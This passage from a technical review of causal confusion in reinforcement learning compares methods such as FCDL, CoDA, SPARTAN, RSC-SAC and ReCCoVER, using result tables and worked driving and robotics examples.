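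To separate this problem from errors in learning the graph, Hwang and colleagues also gave one model the true global graph. These are the average returns in full-fork over eight runs, with their spreads:

| Model | Training | Two corrupted nodes | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 19.00 ± 0.83 | 6.49 ± 0.48 | 5.93 ± 0.71 | 6.84 ± 1.17 |
| CDL | 18.95 ± 1.40 | 9.37 ± 1.33 | 8.23 ± 0.40 | 9.50 ± 1.18 |
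| GRADER | 18.65 ± 0.98 | 9.27 ± 1.31 | 8.79 ± 0.65 | 10.61 ± 1.31 |
| True global graph | 19.64 ± 1.18 | 7.83 ± 0.87 | 8.04 ± 0.62 | 9.66 ± 0.21 |
| FCDL | 19.28 ± 0.87 | 15.27 ± 2.53 | 14.73 ± 1.68 | 13.62 ± 2.56 |

The model with the true global graph lost more than half its return, so learning the global graph more accurately would not have solved the problem. With two corrupted nodes, this model did worse than CDL. Missing a few arrows in the graph may help, because each missing arrow removes an input that could be corrupted. The difference could also come from the network architecture, since the true-graph model used FCDL's and CDL used its own.

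In full-chain, FCDL's lead was smaller and its results varied more. With two corrupted nodes, FCDL scored 13.36 (spread 3.60), compared with 8.71 for CDL and 8.47 for the true-graph model. With six, FCDL scored 12.00 and the true-graph model scored 10.29.

Several models did better with six corrupted nodes than with four, probably because the first node, which always counts towards the reward, starts each test episode in its target colour. If each of the other uncorrupted nodes matches its target by chance one time in five, an agent that never changed anything would earn about 7.5 over 25 steps with two corrupted nodes, 8.3 with four and 10 with six. The true-graph model earned almost the same amounts, so its planning probably achieved very little.

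By this standard, FCDL's advantage also shrinks faster than it appears to in the table. It earned about 7.8 more than the idle agent with two corrupted nodes but only 3.6 more with six.

### Why accuracy falls as more nodes are corrupted

Hwang and colleagues also measured how often each model correctly predicted the next colours of the uncorrupted nodes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In full-fork, FCDL's accuracy was 89% in training and fell to 66%, 58% and 49% with two, four and six corrupted nodes. The true-graph model's accuracy was 90% in training and 34%, 36% and 42% in the same three tests. With six corrupted nodes, FCDL was only about three points ahead of GRADER, less than FCDL's spread of 4.8 points.

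The first node inflates these figures too. No other node influences it, so a model with the right graph should predict it almost perfectly, and it makes up a larger share of the uncorrupted nodes when there are fewer of them. If we assume that both models always predicted it correctly, we can work out their accuracy on the rest:

| Estimated accuracy on the other uncorrupted nodes | Two corrupted nodes | Four | Six |
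|---|---|---|---|
| True global graph | 24% | 24% | 23% |
| FCDL | 62% | 50% | 32% |

On this estimate, the true-graph model was close to guessing throughout, and FCDL was not far above it with six corrupted nodes.

Corruption should not affect FCDL if it always uses the right graph, because that graph masks the corrupted nodes. The decline therefore suggests that the encoder often picks the wrong code. The encoder takes the corrupted colours as inputs, and extreme values can push its output closer to a different code.

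In one example with four codes and two corrupted nodes, all the training situations with the fork structure received the same code, and that code's graph closely matched the true one. Most of the corrupted situations also received this code, but some did not, so the model sometimes failed to identify the context even though it had learned the context and its graph correctly.

### Magnetic: an irrelevant box

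The robot task, which Hwang and colleagues call Magnetic, tests the same idea with continuous positions. The robot's reward at each step is higher the closer its hand is to the ball. In the shifted test, the box is irrelevant and usually far off the table.

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 8.37 ± 0.74 | 0.86 ± 0.45 |
| CDL | 8.75 ± 0.69 | 1.10 ± 0.67 |
| True global graph | 8.42 ± 0.86 | 0.95 ± 0.55 |
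| FCDL | 8.52 ± 0.74 | 4.81 ± 3.01 |

GRADER is missing from this comparison because each of its independence tests took about 30 minutes in this environment. The true global graph was barely better than no graph.

FCDL kept more than half of its training return on average, but with a large spread. If the spread is a standard deviation, the standard error of the average over eight runs is about 1.1, so FCDL's lead of 3.9 over the true-graph model is unlikely to be due to chance. But a single training run could easily do much worse than the average. If half the runs had matched their training return and the other half had failed completely, the average would be about the same and the spread somewhat larger, at about 4.

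Hwang and colleagues also inspected the graphs that FCDL learned. For each sample, they counted how many arrows they would have to add or remove to get the true local graph. With only one code, the count for non-magnetic situations was six, the number of superfluous arrows in the global graph. With more codes, the graphs were more accurate, including in the shifted test. A method that infers a graph for each sample kept three of the six superfluous arrows in a familiar non-magnetic situation and inferred a wrong graph for an unfamiliar one.

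### How many codes the model needs

Full-fork has two contexts, one where the first node is red and one where it is not, so two codes should be enough according to the second theorem. In practice, training was least stable with two codes. Situations kept switching between them, and the codes often collapsed. When two nodes were corrupted, two codes gave an average return of 13.44 with a spread of 5.41, while 4, 8, 16 and 32 codes gave averages between 14.95 and 16.12.

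The spread was still 4.13 with four codes, but fell to 1.16 with eight and was 1.43 with 32. Hwang and colleagues suspect that extra codes reduce the switching. If so, they help training even though the ideal solution does not require them.

Performance varied little with the number of codes above two, which helps because a designer rarely knows how many contexts an environment has. Even with two codes, the average was well above CDL's 9.37. But the ablation used an environment with only two contexts, so it doesn't show how many codes a model would need in a city with hundreds.

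Hwang and colleagues point out that image generators routinely use 512 or 1,024 codes and handle large, varied datasets, which is some evidence that the technique can scale. But an image generator learns its codes by reconstructing pictures, so a poor code causes a visible error. In FCDL, a code whose graph wrongly includes an arrow may cause almost no error until the irrelevant variable takes an unfamiliar value.

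### From the test environments to a real car

These results come from the group that developed the method, in environments it designed or modified so that influences switch off in a known context. This is a reasonable check that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere or how much the method would help there. The contexts were also easy to recognise, because the colour of one node or of two objects determined them completely. In driving, by contrast, an agent might have to infer from several moving objects whether its lane change will affect another vehicle.

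The model also received ready-made state variables, such as positions and colours. A car with a camera receives pixels, and a causal graph over individual pixels would be of little use, so another system would first have to extract the objects and their properties. Hwang and colleagues regard this as a separate problem and say their method could be combined with a solution to it. Extraction mistakes could matter a great deal, though, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian cannot assign the situation to a context with pedestrians.

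They also suggest two ways to make the learned graphs more reliable. A designer who already knows some important contexts could supply them, in which case only the first theorem is needed. Statistical tests of independence within each region could correct the graphs after training. GRADER's tests were very slow in Magnetic, but a check after training would run far less often. Neither suggestion would stop the encoder from assigning the wrong code to an unfamiliar situation.

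A perfect dynamics model would not by itself solve the problem of the traffic light and the pedestrian, because the car has to choose the right action, not just predict the next state. The planner in these experiments had the reward function, and a planner whose reward function penalized hitting a pedestrian would stop. FCDL does not change the reward function or the policy, so a car that has to learn either from experience could still rely on the light when a pedestrian is in the road.

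## Masks, sparse attention and altered training data

A more direct way to keep a policy from relying on the wrong cue is to change its training data. If a driving dataset contains very few pedestrians in front of green lights, we can try to assemble such situations from recorded ones. This requires knowing which parts of each recorded situation were independent at the time, so early work on altered training data also had to find local causal graphs. These methods inferred a separate graph for each transition, without first dividing the state-action space into contexts.

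### Swapping objects between recorded transitions

Silviu Pitis, Elliot Creager and Animesh Garg introduced this approach, called CoDA, in the 2020 paper *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. It relies on the fact that objects that can affect each other usually aren't doing so. Any billiard ball may hit any other, but at a given moment most balls are rolling on their own. A recording of one ball is then valid whatever the other balls are doing, so we can combine it with a recording of another ball from a different moment.

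Suppose two balls, each 5 cm wide, roll along a straight track without friction. Positions are in centimetres and refer to the balls' centres, and speeds are in centimetres per time step.

| Recorded transition | Ball A | Ball B |
|---|---|---|
| First | at 10 with speed 2, moves to 12 | at 60 and at rest, stays at 60 |
| Second | at 50 with speed 10, moves to 60 | at 90 with speed 5, moves to 95 |

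CoDA combines the two in four steps:

1. A mask function takes the state and action of each transition and returns its local causal graph, as a table of ones and zeros. Here neither graph has an arrow between the balls.
2. CoDA finds the groups of variables that have no arrows between them. Each ball is a group of its own.
3. It copies the first transition and replaces ball B with ball B from the second. In the new transition, A moves from 10 to 12 and B moves from 90 to 95.
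4. It applies the mask function to the new state and action, and keeps the transition only if the balls are still separate.

This combination passes and matches what would really have happened. The reverse combination takes A from the second transition and B from the first. A then moves from 50 to 60 while B stays at 60, so both balls end up in the same place. A would have hit B, so a correct mask function rejects this combination in step 4.

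Recombining $n$ recorded transitions, each with $m$ independent parts, gives up to $n^m$ combinations, so a thousand recordings of two separate balls give up to a million. If ball A tended by chance to be fast when ball B was fast in the original data, that correlation is absent from the full set of combinations, although the rejections in step 4 can introduce a new one.

In the driving log of 10,000 frames, only 10 showed a pedestrian on green, while 1,000 showed one on red. Over a single time step, the light's colour usually has no direct effect on how the car moves or where the pedestrian steps next. CoDA could therefore replace the red light with a green one in those 1,000 frames, which would give the car 1,010 examples of a pedestrian on green. The reward for each new frame has to come from a known or learned reward function.

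However, the swap doesn't add new actions. If the car braked in all 1,000 of those frames, the new data show that braking on green carries a penalty of 1, but not that driving on carries a penalty of 100. The log would also need frames, preferably from a simulator, in which the car drove towards a pedestrian.

### False data from a wrong mask

If the mask function misses collisions, CoDA will accept the combination in which both balls end up at 60. CoDA can also go wrong when the original transition contains a collision. Suppose A is at 50 with speed 10 and B is at rest at 60. A rolls 5 cm, hits B and stops at 55, and B takes over its speed and reaches 65. If the mask function misses this collision, CoDA may copy ball B into the first transition. A then rolls slowly from 10 to 12 at the far end of the track, while B starts moving without being hit. An agent that trains on this data will learn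 that resting balls sometimes move by themselves.

The opposite error does less damage. If a mask includes an arrow that doesn't exist, it only prevents a valid swap, so the agent gets less extra data but learns nothing false.

Pitis and colleagues warn that a poor model of the local structure could "create causally invalid data that hurts agent performance". Step 4 is especially vulnerable because it applies the mask function where the function is least reliable, to combinations that may never have occurred in its training data.

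A correct mask does not guarantee that a swap is valid. Pitis and colleagues describe two rooms, one with an icy floor. The floor is the same everywhere within each room, so neither local graph needs an arrow from the floor to the robot's movement. But a swap that puts the icy floor under a robot from the other room would show the robot gripping the ice as if it were a dry floor. Pitis and colleagues therefore also require the laws of motion to be the same in both original transitions and the new one, which comparing masks does not check.

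### What CoDA achieved

The first experiment used a simulation in which four objects bounce around and the agent must steer some of them to fixed positions. CoDA with the true mask learned fastest, and CoDA with a learned mask still learned faster than the same agent without extra data. Using the network behind the learned mask to generate whole transitions worked poorly. So it was easier to learn whether objects interact than to predict what happens when they do, at least in this environment and with only three random seeds.

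In a version of Pong, the agent had to learn from a fixed dataset. These are its success rates with different kinds of extra data:

| Recorded steps | No extra data | Equal amount from a learned dynamics model | Equal amount from CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 77.8% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 85.0% |

CoDA helped about as much as doubling the real data. It also roughly doubled learning speed in two simulated robot tasks, but in those tasks the mask was a hand-written rule that treated objects more than 10 cm apart as independent.

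These tests measured how quickly the agents learned or how often they succeeded, but not whether CoDA stopped an agent from relying on a misleading cue. Ding and colleagues did test this for MoCoDA, a 2022 successor to CoDA, and it performed poorly.

### Attention weights, learned masks and gradients

CoDA's learned mask came from a transformer, a kind of neural network that can represent each object by a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with a weighted average of features from all the tokens, using weights called attention. If ball A's token has zero weight in every update of ball B's token, and no information from ball A reaches ball B through a third object, ball A cannot influence the prediction for ball B. Pitis and colleagues trained the transformer to predict the next state, then multiplied the attention tables of its layers to find all direct and indirect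 routes of influence between objects.

In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) object that ordinary attention is an unreliable guide to local structure. Suppose only object 1 affects object 2. A transformer can give objects 3 and 4 more weight than object 1 and still predict object 2 well, as long as object 1 gets some weight and later layers cancel the contributions of objects 3 and 4. A threshold on the weights may then keep the two irrelevant objects and drop the relevant one.

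In neural contextual decomposition (NCD), which Hwang and colleagues proposed in 2023, one network takes the current values of an outcome's parents and outputs a mask with a one or a zero for each parent. A second network predicts the outcome from only the parents marked one. NCD then groups situations with the same mask into a context. FCDL instead chooses a code first and derives the graph from it.

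ELDEN, also from 2023, uses gradients. After training a dynamics model, we can ask how much its prediction for object $j$ would change if we moved object $i$ very slightly:

$$\left| \frac{\partial \hat{s}'_j}{\partial s_i} \right|$$

If this derivative is close to zero, $i$ has no local influence on $j$. ELDEN used this result to guide exploration by rewarding the agent for reaching states where it was unsure whether one thing affected another. Lei and colleagues point out that the method has to keep the derivatives small during training, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments.

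The derivative is a natural test for continuous quantities, but it doesn't work for discrete ones such as the color of a traffic light, which jumps from red to green. A variable with a small derivative can also still ruin a prediction. In the earlier example, the model's error was 0.01 times the position of the magnetic box, so the derivative is 0.01. A test with a threshold of 0.02 would find no influence, but a box far off the table would still ruin the prediction. So after finding that an arrow is inactive, the model also has to leave the variable out to protect the prediction.

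### Hard attention in SPARTAN

SPARTAN is a transformer that does leave variables out. For each pair of objects and in each layer, it draws a one or a zero:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\right)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers that the network computes from the tokens of objects $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ converts their product to a probability. A zero blocks all information from $j$ to $i$ in that layer.

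Information can still take a detour. If object 3 informs object 2 in the first layer, and object 2 informs object 1 in the second, then object 3 affects the prediction for object 1 even though neither layer connects them directly. SPARTAN counts such routes by multiplying the tables:

$$\bar{A} = (A^{L} + I) \cdots (A^{2} + I)(A^{1} + I)$$

The superscripts number the layers, and the identity matrix $I$ is included because each object always keeps its own information. The entry $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the number of routes from $j$ to $i$. In the example, $\bar{A}_{13} = 1$. The local graph has an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if there is at least one such route.

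Training minimises the expected number of routes, written $|\bar{A}|$, as long as the average prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ stays within a target $\tau$:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0} \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[|\bar{A}|\right] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] - \tau\right)$$

The target is the error of a model with all its connections. While the error is above the target, the weight $\lambda$ rises and training focuses on accuracy. Once the error is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and training removes connections.

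SPARTAN's rule could help with rare contexts. In the earlier example with one pedestrian on green per 10,000 frames, including pedestrians improved the loss by slightly less than the fixed penalty. Under SPARTAN's rule, dropping the pedestrian would push the error above the target, and $\lambda$ would rise until the connection returned. But this works only if the fully connected model learned to use the pedestrian. The improvement could also be too small to distinguish from noise in the error estimate.

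### Removed objects and changed physics

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in three domains:

- **Interventional Pong** has two paddles, a ball and a score.
- **CREATE** is a two-dimensional physics simulation with balls, walls, ladders that balls climb, and cannons that launch them.
- **Traffic** uses recordings of real roads from the Waymo Open Dataset. A scene contains about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines, and the model predicts nine seconds of one vehicle's motion from up to one second of history.

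In the two simulations, the models received images instead of positions and speeds. But the researchers supplied each object's outline, so the models did not have to find the objects themselves.

SPARTAN predicted about as accurately as an ordinary transformer, and its graphs were much more accurate. In CREATE, they differed from the true local graphs by 1.17 arrows on average, compared with 6.29 for the transformer and 8.77 for a model with one global graph. The transformer had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers used the true graphs to choose its attention threshold.

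The distractor test removed every object that was not a parent of the one to be predicted. A model that uses only the local parents should be unaffected. These are the average changes in prediction error, counting increases and decreases alike:

| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1,140% | 138% | 32.8% |
| Transformer limited to nearby objects | not tested | not tested | 25.5% |
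| One global graph | 22.2% | 73.6% | not tested |
| SPARTAN | 24.5% | 28.6% | 13.9% |

The global graph did slightly better than SPARTAN in Pong, where nearly the same influences are active all the time. SPARTAN did clearly better in CREATE, where influences start and stop as objects meet. The traffic result also shows why a simple distance rule is not enough, since a vehicle far ahead in the same lane can matter while a much closer one in the oncoming lane usually does not.

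SPARTAN's error still changed by 14 to 29%, so its predictions depended partly on the removed objects. The traffic figure is harder to interpret because people judged which vehicles were relevant, and some of the removed ones may have mattered.

In a further test, SPARTAN was trained on several versions of each simulation with altered physics, such as Pong with gravity on the left side or with a paddle that avoids the ball. For each version it learned an extra token, which could connect only to the objects whose behaviour had changed. At test time, it was given five recordings from an unlabelled version and searched for the token that fitted them best. The versions not seen in training combined known changes, such as gravity on the left with an altered bounce off the paddles, or added extra ladders and walls.

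SPARTAN had the lowest errors in both familiar and unfamiliar versions. The extra token doesn't fully explain this advantage, because the global-graph model adapted in a similar way and did worse. Lei and colleagues expect SPARTAN to struggle with entirely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, because no token may represent it. They also don't prove that the method finds the true graph when the number of objects varies.

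These experiments measured predictions but not the returns of agents that plan with those predictions. The 2025 conference version of *SPARTAN* summarises the same kinds of tests, but its abstract mostly describes the learned structure as context-dependent "interaction" structure, while the earlier abstract called it causal.

### A new graph for each candidate action

Which influences are active often depends on what the agent does. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a robot arm in front of a red block and a blue one. If the gripper pushes the red block, the red block may hit the blue one, so the graph needs arrows from the gripper to the red block and from the red block to the blue one. If the gripper grasps the red block instead, the arrow between the blocks may disappear.

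CoDA's mask function and FCDL's encoder also take the action as input, so their graphs can already change with it. WhatIf adds a step that infers the blocks' mass and friction, and any random disturbance, from what happened after the actual push. It then holds these fixed, builds a new graph for each alternative action and predicts the result. An object that neither the actual nor the alternative action affects keeps its actual motion, so it cannot influence the comparison.

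The inference needs assumptions that the data can't confirm. Suppose two kinds of push each move a block successfully half the time. Light blocks could respond to both pushes and heavy blocks to neither, or each push could work on exactly the blocks where the other fails. If the robot tries only one push per block, both explanations fit its data equally well, even though switching to the other push would never change the outcome under the first and would always reverse it under the second. Yang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and WhatIf resolves it through the structure of its model.

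Yang and colleagues also discuss two other recent object-based models. FIOC-WM, from 2025, learns modular interactions between objects, and Dyn-O separates the features that matter for the dynamics from the rest. Yang and colleagues argue that such models do not rebuild the graph for a different action while keeping the physical situation fixed. *WhatIf* gives a detailed plan for comparing them, including a test without the rebuilt graphs, but it reports no results, so its advantage over SPARTAN is still a hypothesis.

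### Breaking correlations without finding their contexts

A designer can also try to break correlations everywhere, without identifying where they mislead. Ding and colleagues do this for correlations, such as the one between brightness and traffic, that come from a hidden common cause.

They extend the MDP to a state-confounded MDP, in which a hidden variable $c_t$ with distribution $P^c$ also affects the next state:

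$$s^i_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{P}^i_t(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, c_t)$$

In the driving example, the hidden variable stands for the sun and human activity, which together determine brightness and traffic density. The robust version of the problem asks for the policy with the best return under the worst distribution of the hidden variable:

$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}^\sigma(P^c)} \tilde{V}^{\pi,P}(s)$$

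$\tilde{V}^{\pi,P}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the hidden variable has distribution $P$, and $\mathcal{U}^\sigma(P^c)$ contains all distributions within distance $\sigma$ of the training distribution $P^c$.

Older robust methods instead let the transition probabilities for each state and action vary within a fixed distance. A small distance may exclude heavy traffic at night, while a large one includes absurd possibilities and makes the policy overcautious. Ding and colleagues prove that in some environments, when the hidden variable's distribution can shift far enough, the older robust policy falls short by at least an eighth of the maximum possible return, whatever distance the designer chooses.

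The agent can't observe the hidden variable, so their algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates the effects of changing it. It picks a random state variable $i$ and replaces its value with the value from another recorded state $k$. It chooses $k$ to maximise

$$\frac{\|s^i_t - s^i_k\|^2}{\sum_{j \neq i} \|s^j_t - s^j_k\|^2}$$

The other state should therefore differ from the current one as much as possible in variable $i$ and as little as possible in everything else. Suppose the current state has brightness 0.9 and traffic density 0.8, and the candidates are $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.7)$. For brightness, the first scores $0.64 / 0.36 \approx 1.8$ and the second scores $0.49 / 0.01 = 49$. The algorithm picks the second, so the altered state has brightness 0.2 and traffic density 0.8, which is heavy traffic in the dark.

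A learned model with a single causal graph then predicts the reward and the next state, and SAC trains on a mixture of real and altered data. Unlike CoDA, RSC-SAC doesn't check whether a swap is valid. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swaps sometimes break real causal links as well as spurious ones. The theorem about robust policies doesn't guarantee that RSC-SAC will find one, because swapping only roughly approximates changing the hidden variable.

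### Driving and manipulation results

The eight tasks use a driving simulator and a robot-arm simulator. In four of them (Brightness, CarType, Lift and Wipe), the correlation links something relevant to something irrelevant. In the other four, both sides matter. In Door, for example, the positions of the door and its handle are correlated. A score of 1 is what ordinary SAC earned without a shift. All columns but the last show scores after the correlation changed:

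| Task | SAC | MoCoDA | RSC-SAC | RSC-SAC, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (driving) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CarType (driving) | 0.63 | 0.23 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Behavior (driving) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing (driving) | 0.81 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Lift (robot arm) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wipe (robot arm) | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Stack (robot arm) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
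| Door (robot arm) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC lost little or none of its score in the driving tasks, but more than a third in Door. Altering anywhere from 20 to 70% of the data worked well. At 1% the policy was no more robust than SAC, and above 80% it did badly even without a shift.

One experiment tested whether RSC-SAC helps just by encouraging the agent to use fewer inputs. Adding a sparsity penalty to SAC helped when one of the correlated variables was irrelevant, but not when both mattered. This is expected, because dropping either variable then removes information the agent needs.

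Removing the learned graph lowered the score in Behavior from 1.02 to 0.51, while removing the model of the hidden variable lowered it to 0.66.

MoCoDA did badly, but these results are a poor test of CoDA's basic idea. Ding and colleagues gave MoCoDA an approximate causal graph instead of the true one, and it scored only 0.41 to 0.79 even without a shift, so something had gone wrong before the correlation changed. A faulty graph may have let in false data.

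RSC-SAC also has a weakness in the pedestrian and traffic light example. A swap can easily produce a pedestrian at a green light, but the reward for continuing to drive comes from the learned model. If the model has seen only ten such frames, it may have learned that driving through a green light is safe. It would then label the new data wrongly and reinforce the same mistake in the policy. A sparse global graph can avoid this problem in Brightness by dropping a variable that is irrelevant everywhere, but it has to keep the traffic light, which is relevant in some states.

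### One graph per situation or a few shared contexts

Hwang and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that methods which infer a graph for each sample overfit. Finding which variables matter in a transition requires comparing it with similar transitions. FCDL does this by assigning many situations the same code, and therefore the same graph. NCD infers a mask for each sample separately, so two nearly identical situations can receive different masks. NCD inferred the wrong graph when the magnetic box was in an unfamiliar position, and it had lower returns than FCDL in the shifted tests.

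But a short list of contexts becomes impractical when many objects can interact. Ten balls form 45 pairs. If at most two pairs touch at once, there are $1 + 45 + 990 = 1{,}036$ possible sets of contacts. With FCDL's 16 codes, many of these sets would have to share a graph, which would contain arrows that most of them don't need. SPARTAN uses the same network for every pair, so it doesn't need a list. If it learns from two balls that distant objects don't affect each other, it can apply this to a third. It can also handle scenes with more objects than it was trained on, whereas FCDL assumes a fixed set of variables.

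The experiments don't settle the matter, because Lei and colleagues didn't compare SPARTAN with FCDL or NCD. The tests also differed, since removing a distant vehicle leaves a scene that looks fairly normal, while Hwang and colleagues moved the box a hundred table-widths away. SPARTAN computes its connections from the objects' features, so an extreme position could switch on a connection that should be off.

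Shared contexts don't remove this risk, since FCDL's encoder also picked the wrong code for some corrupted states. Both approaches depend on a network that recognises which influences are active in an unfamiliar situation. A fair comparison would run both approaches in one environment with many possible interactions, and test each with missing objects and with extreme values. Until then, explicit contexts look more suitable when they are few and easy to name, such as a pedestrian in the road, and per-situation graphs for a junction where the number of vehicles keeps changing.

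## Using interventions to find the cues a policy relies on

Masks and altered data change how an agent learns, but a developer who already has a trained policy needs to find out which cues it relies on, preferably before deploying it. Suau and colleagues did this in the Frozen T-Maze by replacing the green signal with purple, but they knew in advance which variable to change. Gajcin and Dusparic, who gave the arm-pain example, designed ReCCoVER to search for the variable as well.

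### How ReCCoVER tests a policy

ReCCoVER needs a trained policy and its estimates of how valuable each state is. It has five steps:

1. Find the critical states. A state is critical if its value is higher than that of every state the agent can reach from it in one action. These are usually moments when the agent is about to collect a large reward.
2. Train a second network that holds a separate policy for each subset of the features (the state variables). Each training episode picks a subset at random and hides the other features.
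3. Take a critical state and set one feature to another value, which is the intervention $do(f \to v)$. Keep the result only if it is an unusual state.
4. Run the original policy for a few steps from the altered state, then do the same with each subset policy.
5. Flag the critical state if some subset policy earns much more than the original.

In step 3, a state that occurred $n$ times in the agent's recorded experience has a novelty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1 if it never occurred. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9, so only states that had occurred at most once could pass.

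The comparison in step 5 checks whether the original policy failed only because the intervention made the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. If so, the subset policies will fail too. If one of them succeeds, the task was possible, and the features hidden from that policy are the likely source of the original policy's error.

Suppose a car's policy relies only on the traffic light. We take a state where the light is green and the road is clear, and put a pedestrian in the road. The policy keeps driving. A subset policy without access to the light has to rely on the pedestrian instead, and it stops because stopping was the correct action in every frame of the driving log with a pedestrian. ReCCoVER would flag the state and identify the light as the feature to ignore there.

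The comparison can be wrong in both directions. If no pedestrian ever appeared in training, all the subset policies might also drive on, and we would wrongly conclude that the task was impossible. A subset policy can also outperform the original by luck, or because the original performs badly on unfamiliar values in general.

### The taxi and the lead car

In the first experiment, a taxi on a 5×5 grid picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger that normally predicts the destination. To produce a policy that relied on this description, they made the destination feature useless by randomising it during training.

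ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and tested about nine altered versions of each. It flagged four states, one for each possible destination, in which the taxi was about to drop off the passenger. When the destination changed, the confused policy failed, while a policy that saw the destination but not the description succeeded. ReCCoVER flagged no pick-up states, because the destination doesn't matter at that point.

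In the second experiment, an agent followed another car towards a traffic light and a goal beyond it. At each step the agent could move forward or stay. This time Gajcin and Dusparic randomised the colour of the light, so the agent learned to copy the car in front. ReCCoVER found two critical states, one at the light and one a step before the goal, and flagged the one at the light. In the altered version of that state, the light was red but the lead car kept going, and the agent followed it through.

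The lead car here is close enough for the agent to hit, so a designer can't simply remove it from the inputs. The car's action is a locally irrelevant cause because the agent has to stay stopped at a red light whatever the car does, but elsewhere needs to track it to avoid a collision.

Gajcin and Dusparic then trained corrected policies by randomising different features in different parts of the state space. The corrected taxi policy had to ignore the passenger's description after the pick-up, and the corrected traffic policy had to ignore the lead car's action at a red light. ReCCoVER flagged no states for either policy.

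### Planted errors and hand-picked regions

These results show that ReCCoVER can find a planted error, but it is much less clear that it would find one that arose in ordinary training. Randomising the destination made it useless to the taxi's policy, whereas an ordinary policy might use both the destination and the description, and make errors only for certain combinations of the two.

The search was also small. Gajcin and Dusparic tried four of the 32 possible subsets of five features, and three of the 64 possible subsets of six features. In both cases, one of the subsets they tried left out only the misleading feature. In the traffic grid, each test lasted one step and the agent had only two actions, so even a policy that never moved would have passed the red-light test.

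ReCCoVER flags individual states, but the correction applied to whole regions, such as "after the pick-up". Gajcin and Dusparic chose these regions manually by examining the flagged cases. They describe the work as exploratory and hope to automate this step. Choosing the regions may be the hardest step, since FCDL also seemed to fail most often at recognising the context.

Another problem with the traffic correction is that the corrected policy trained with lead cars that sometimes ran red lights, which alone could have taught the agent not to copy them. Training a policy with access to every feature on the same cars would show whether the advice about features also helped.

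The second check was also narrower than the first. Critical states depend on the policy's own value estimates, and ReCCoVER found only one critical state for the corrected traffic policy. If this was the state beside the goal, the check didn't test how the policy behaves at the light.

I would also question the choice of critical states for safety purposes.

 

Gajcin and Dusparic use near-collisions to motivate the focus on critical states, but a near-collision normally has a low value, so it isn't a local maximum of value. ReCCoVER can reach a near-collision only if changing a single feature of a high-value state produces one.

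### Looking for evidence against a causal model

Volodin and colleagues intervene earlier, during learning, and target a causal model rather than a policy. In their grid world, KeyChest, the agent loses health at every step and regains it by eating food. It can also collect keys, which open chests that give a reward.

On two of the three maps, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats. The food signal sometimes shows food in cells that contain none. "Food and at least one key" therefore predicts a rise in health better than food alone, and the model learns that keys improve health. To disprove this, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

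Volodin and colleagues define the right graph as the one that predicts best under the least favourable way of collecting data:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G)$$

$L_\pi(G)$ is the prediction error of graph $G$ on data from policy $\pi$. Suppose one cue is wrong 5% of the time everywhere, and a second is wrong only in one state, which takes ten correct choices in a row to reach. Random actions reach that state about once in a thousand attempts, so the second cue's error on data from random actions is only about 0.1%. A policy that heads straight for that state raises the second cue's error to 100% while the first cue's stays at 5%, so the definition favours the first cue.

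The method alternates between fitting a model and training an agent to find evidence against it. Volodin and colleagues compared three rewards for this agent:

- **Loss** rewards the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.
- **Edge** picks one arrow and rewards the agent for breaking the pattern, for example by having keys while its health is low.
- **Node** rewards the agent for bringing one variable to a chosen value while changing little else.

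Random actions were enough to find the true graph on the map with randomly placed items and no built-in correlation. On the other two maps, random actions and an agent trained on the ordinary reward almost never found it, while interventions found it more often. In 10 runs per setting, Loss worked best on the fixed map because Edge and Node must first pick the right arrow or variable to test.

Volodin and colleagues also prove that random actions are enough to find the right graph if some graph predicts everything perfectly and the learner can always find the best fit, because a random policy will occasionally produce any possible behavior. Directed interventions are useful because real data are noisy and limited. The experiments used hand-made features and a linear model, and they tested whether the graph was correct but not whether it helped an agent act better.

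### Exploration as a test of causal hypotheses

In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to agents that learn by acting. They formalise the problem of identifying causal structure in an MDP and find that the policy that collects the data largely determines whether an agent can avoid spurious correlations. Without enough exploration, even algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees can fail. Under such a guarantee, the agent acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps with high probability, but only in the training environment, where relying on the wrong cue may not reduce reward.

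As a remedy, Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy that lets the agent test causal hypotheses by interacting with the environment. In the traffic example, the agent would seek out moments when the lead car's behaviour does not match the light. The researchers report that this strategy avoided causal confusion better than existing methods and improved robustness and generalisation in a range of tasks.

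### Interventions when the graph changes

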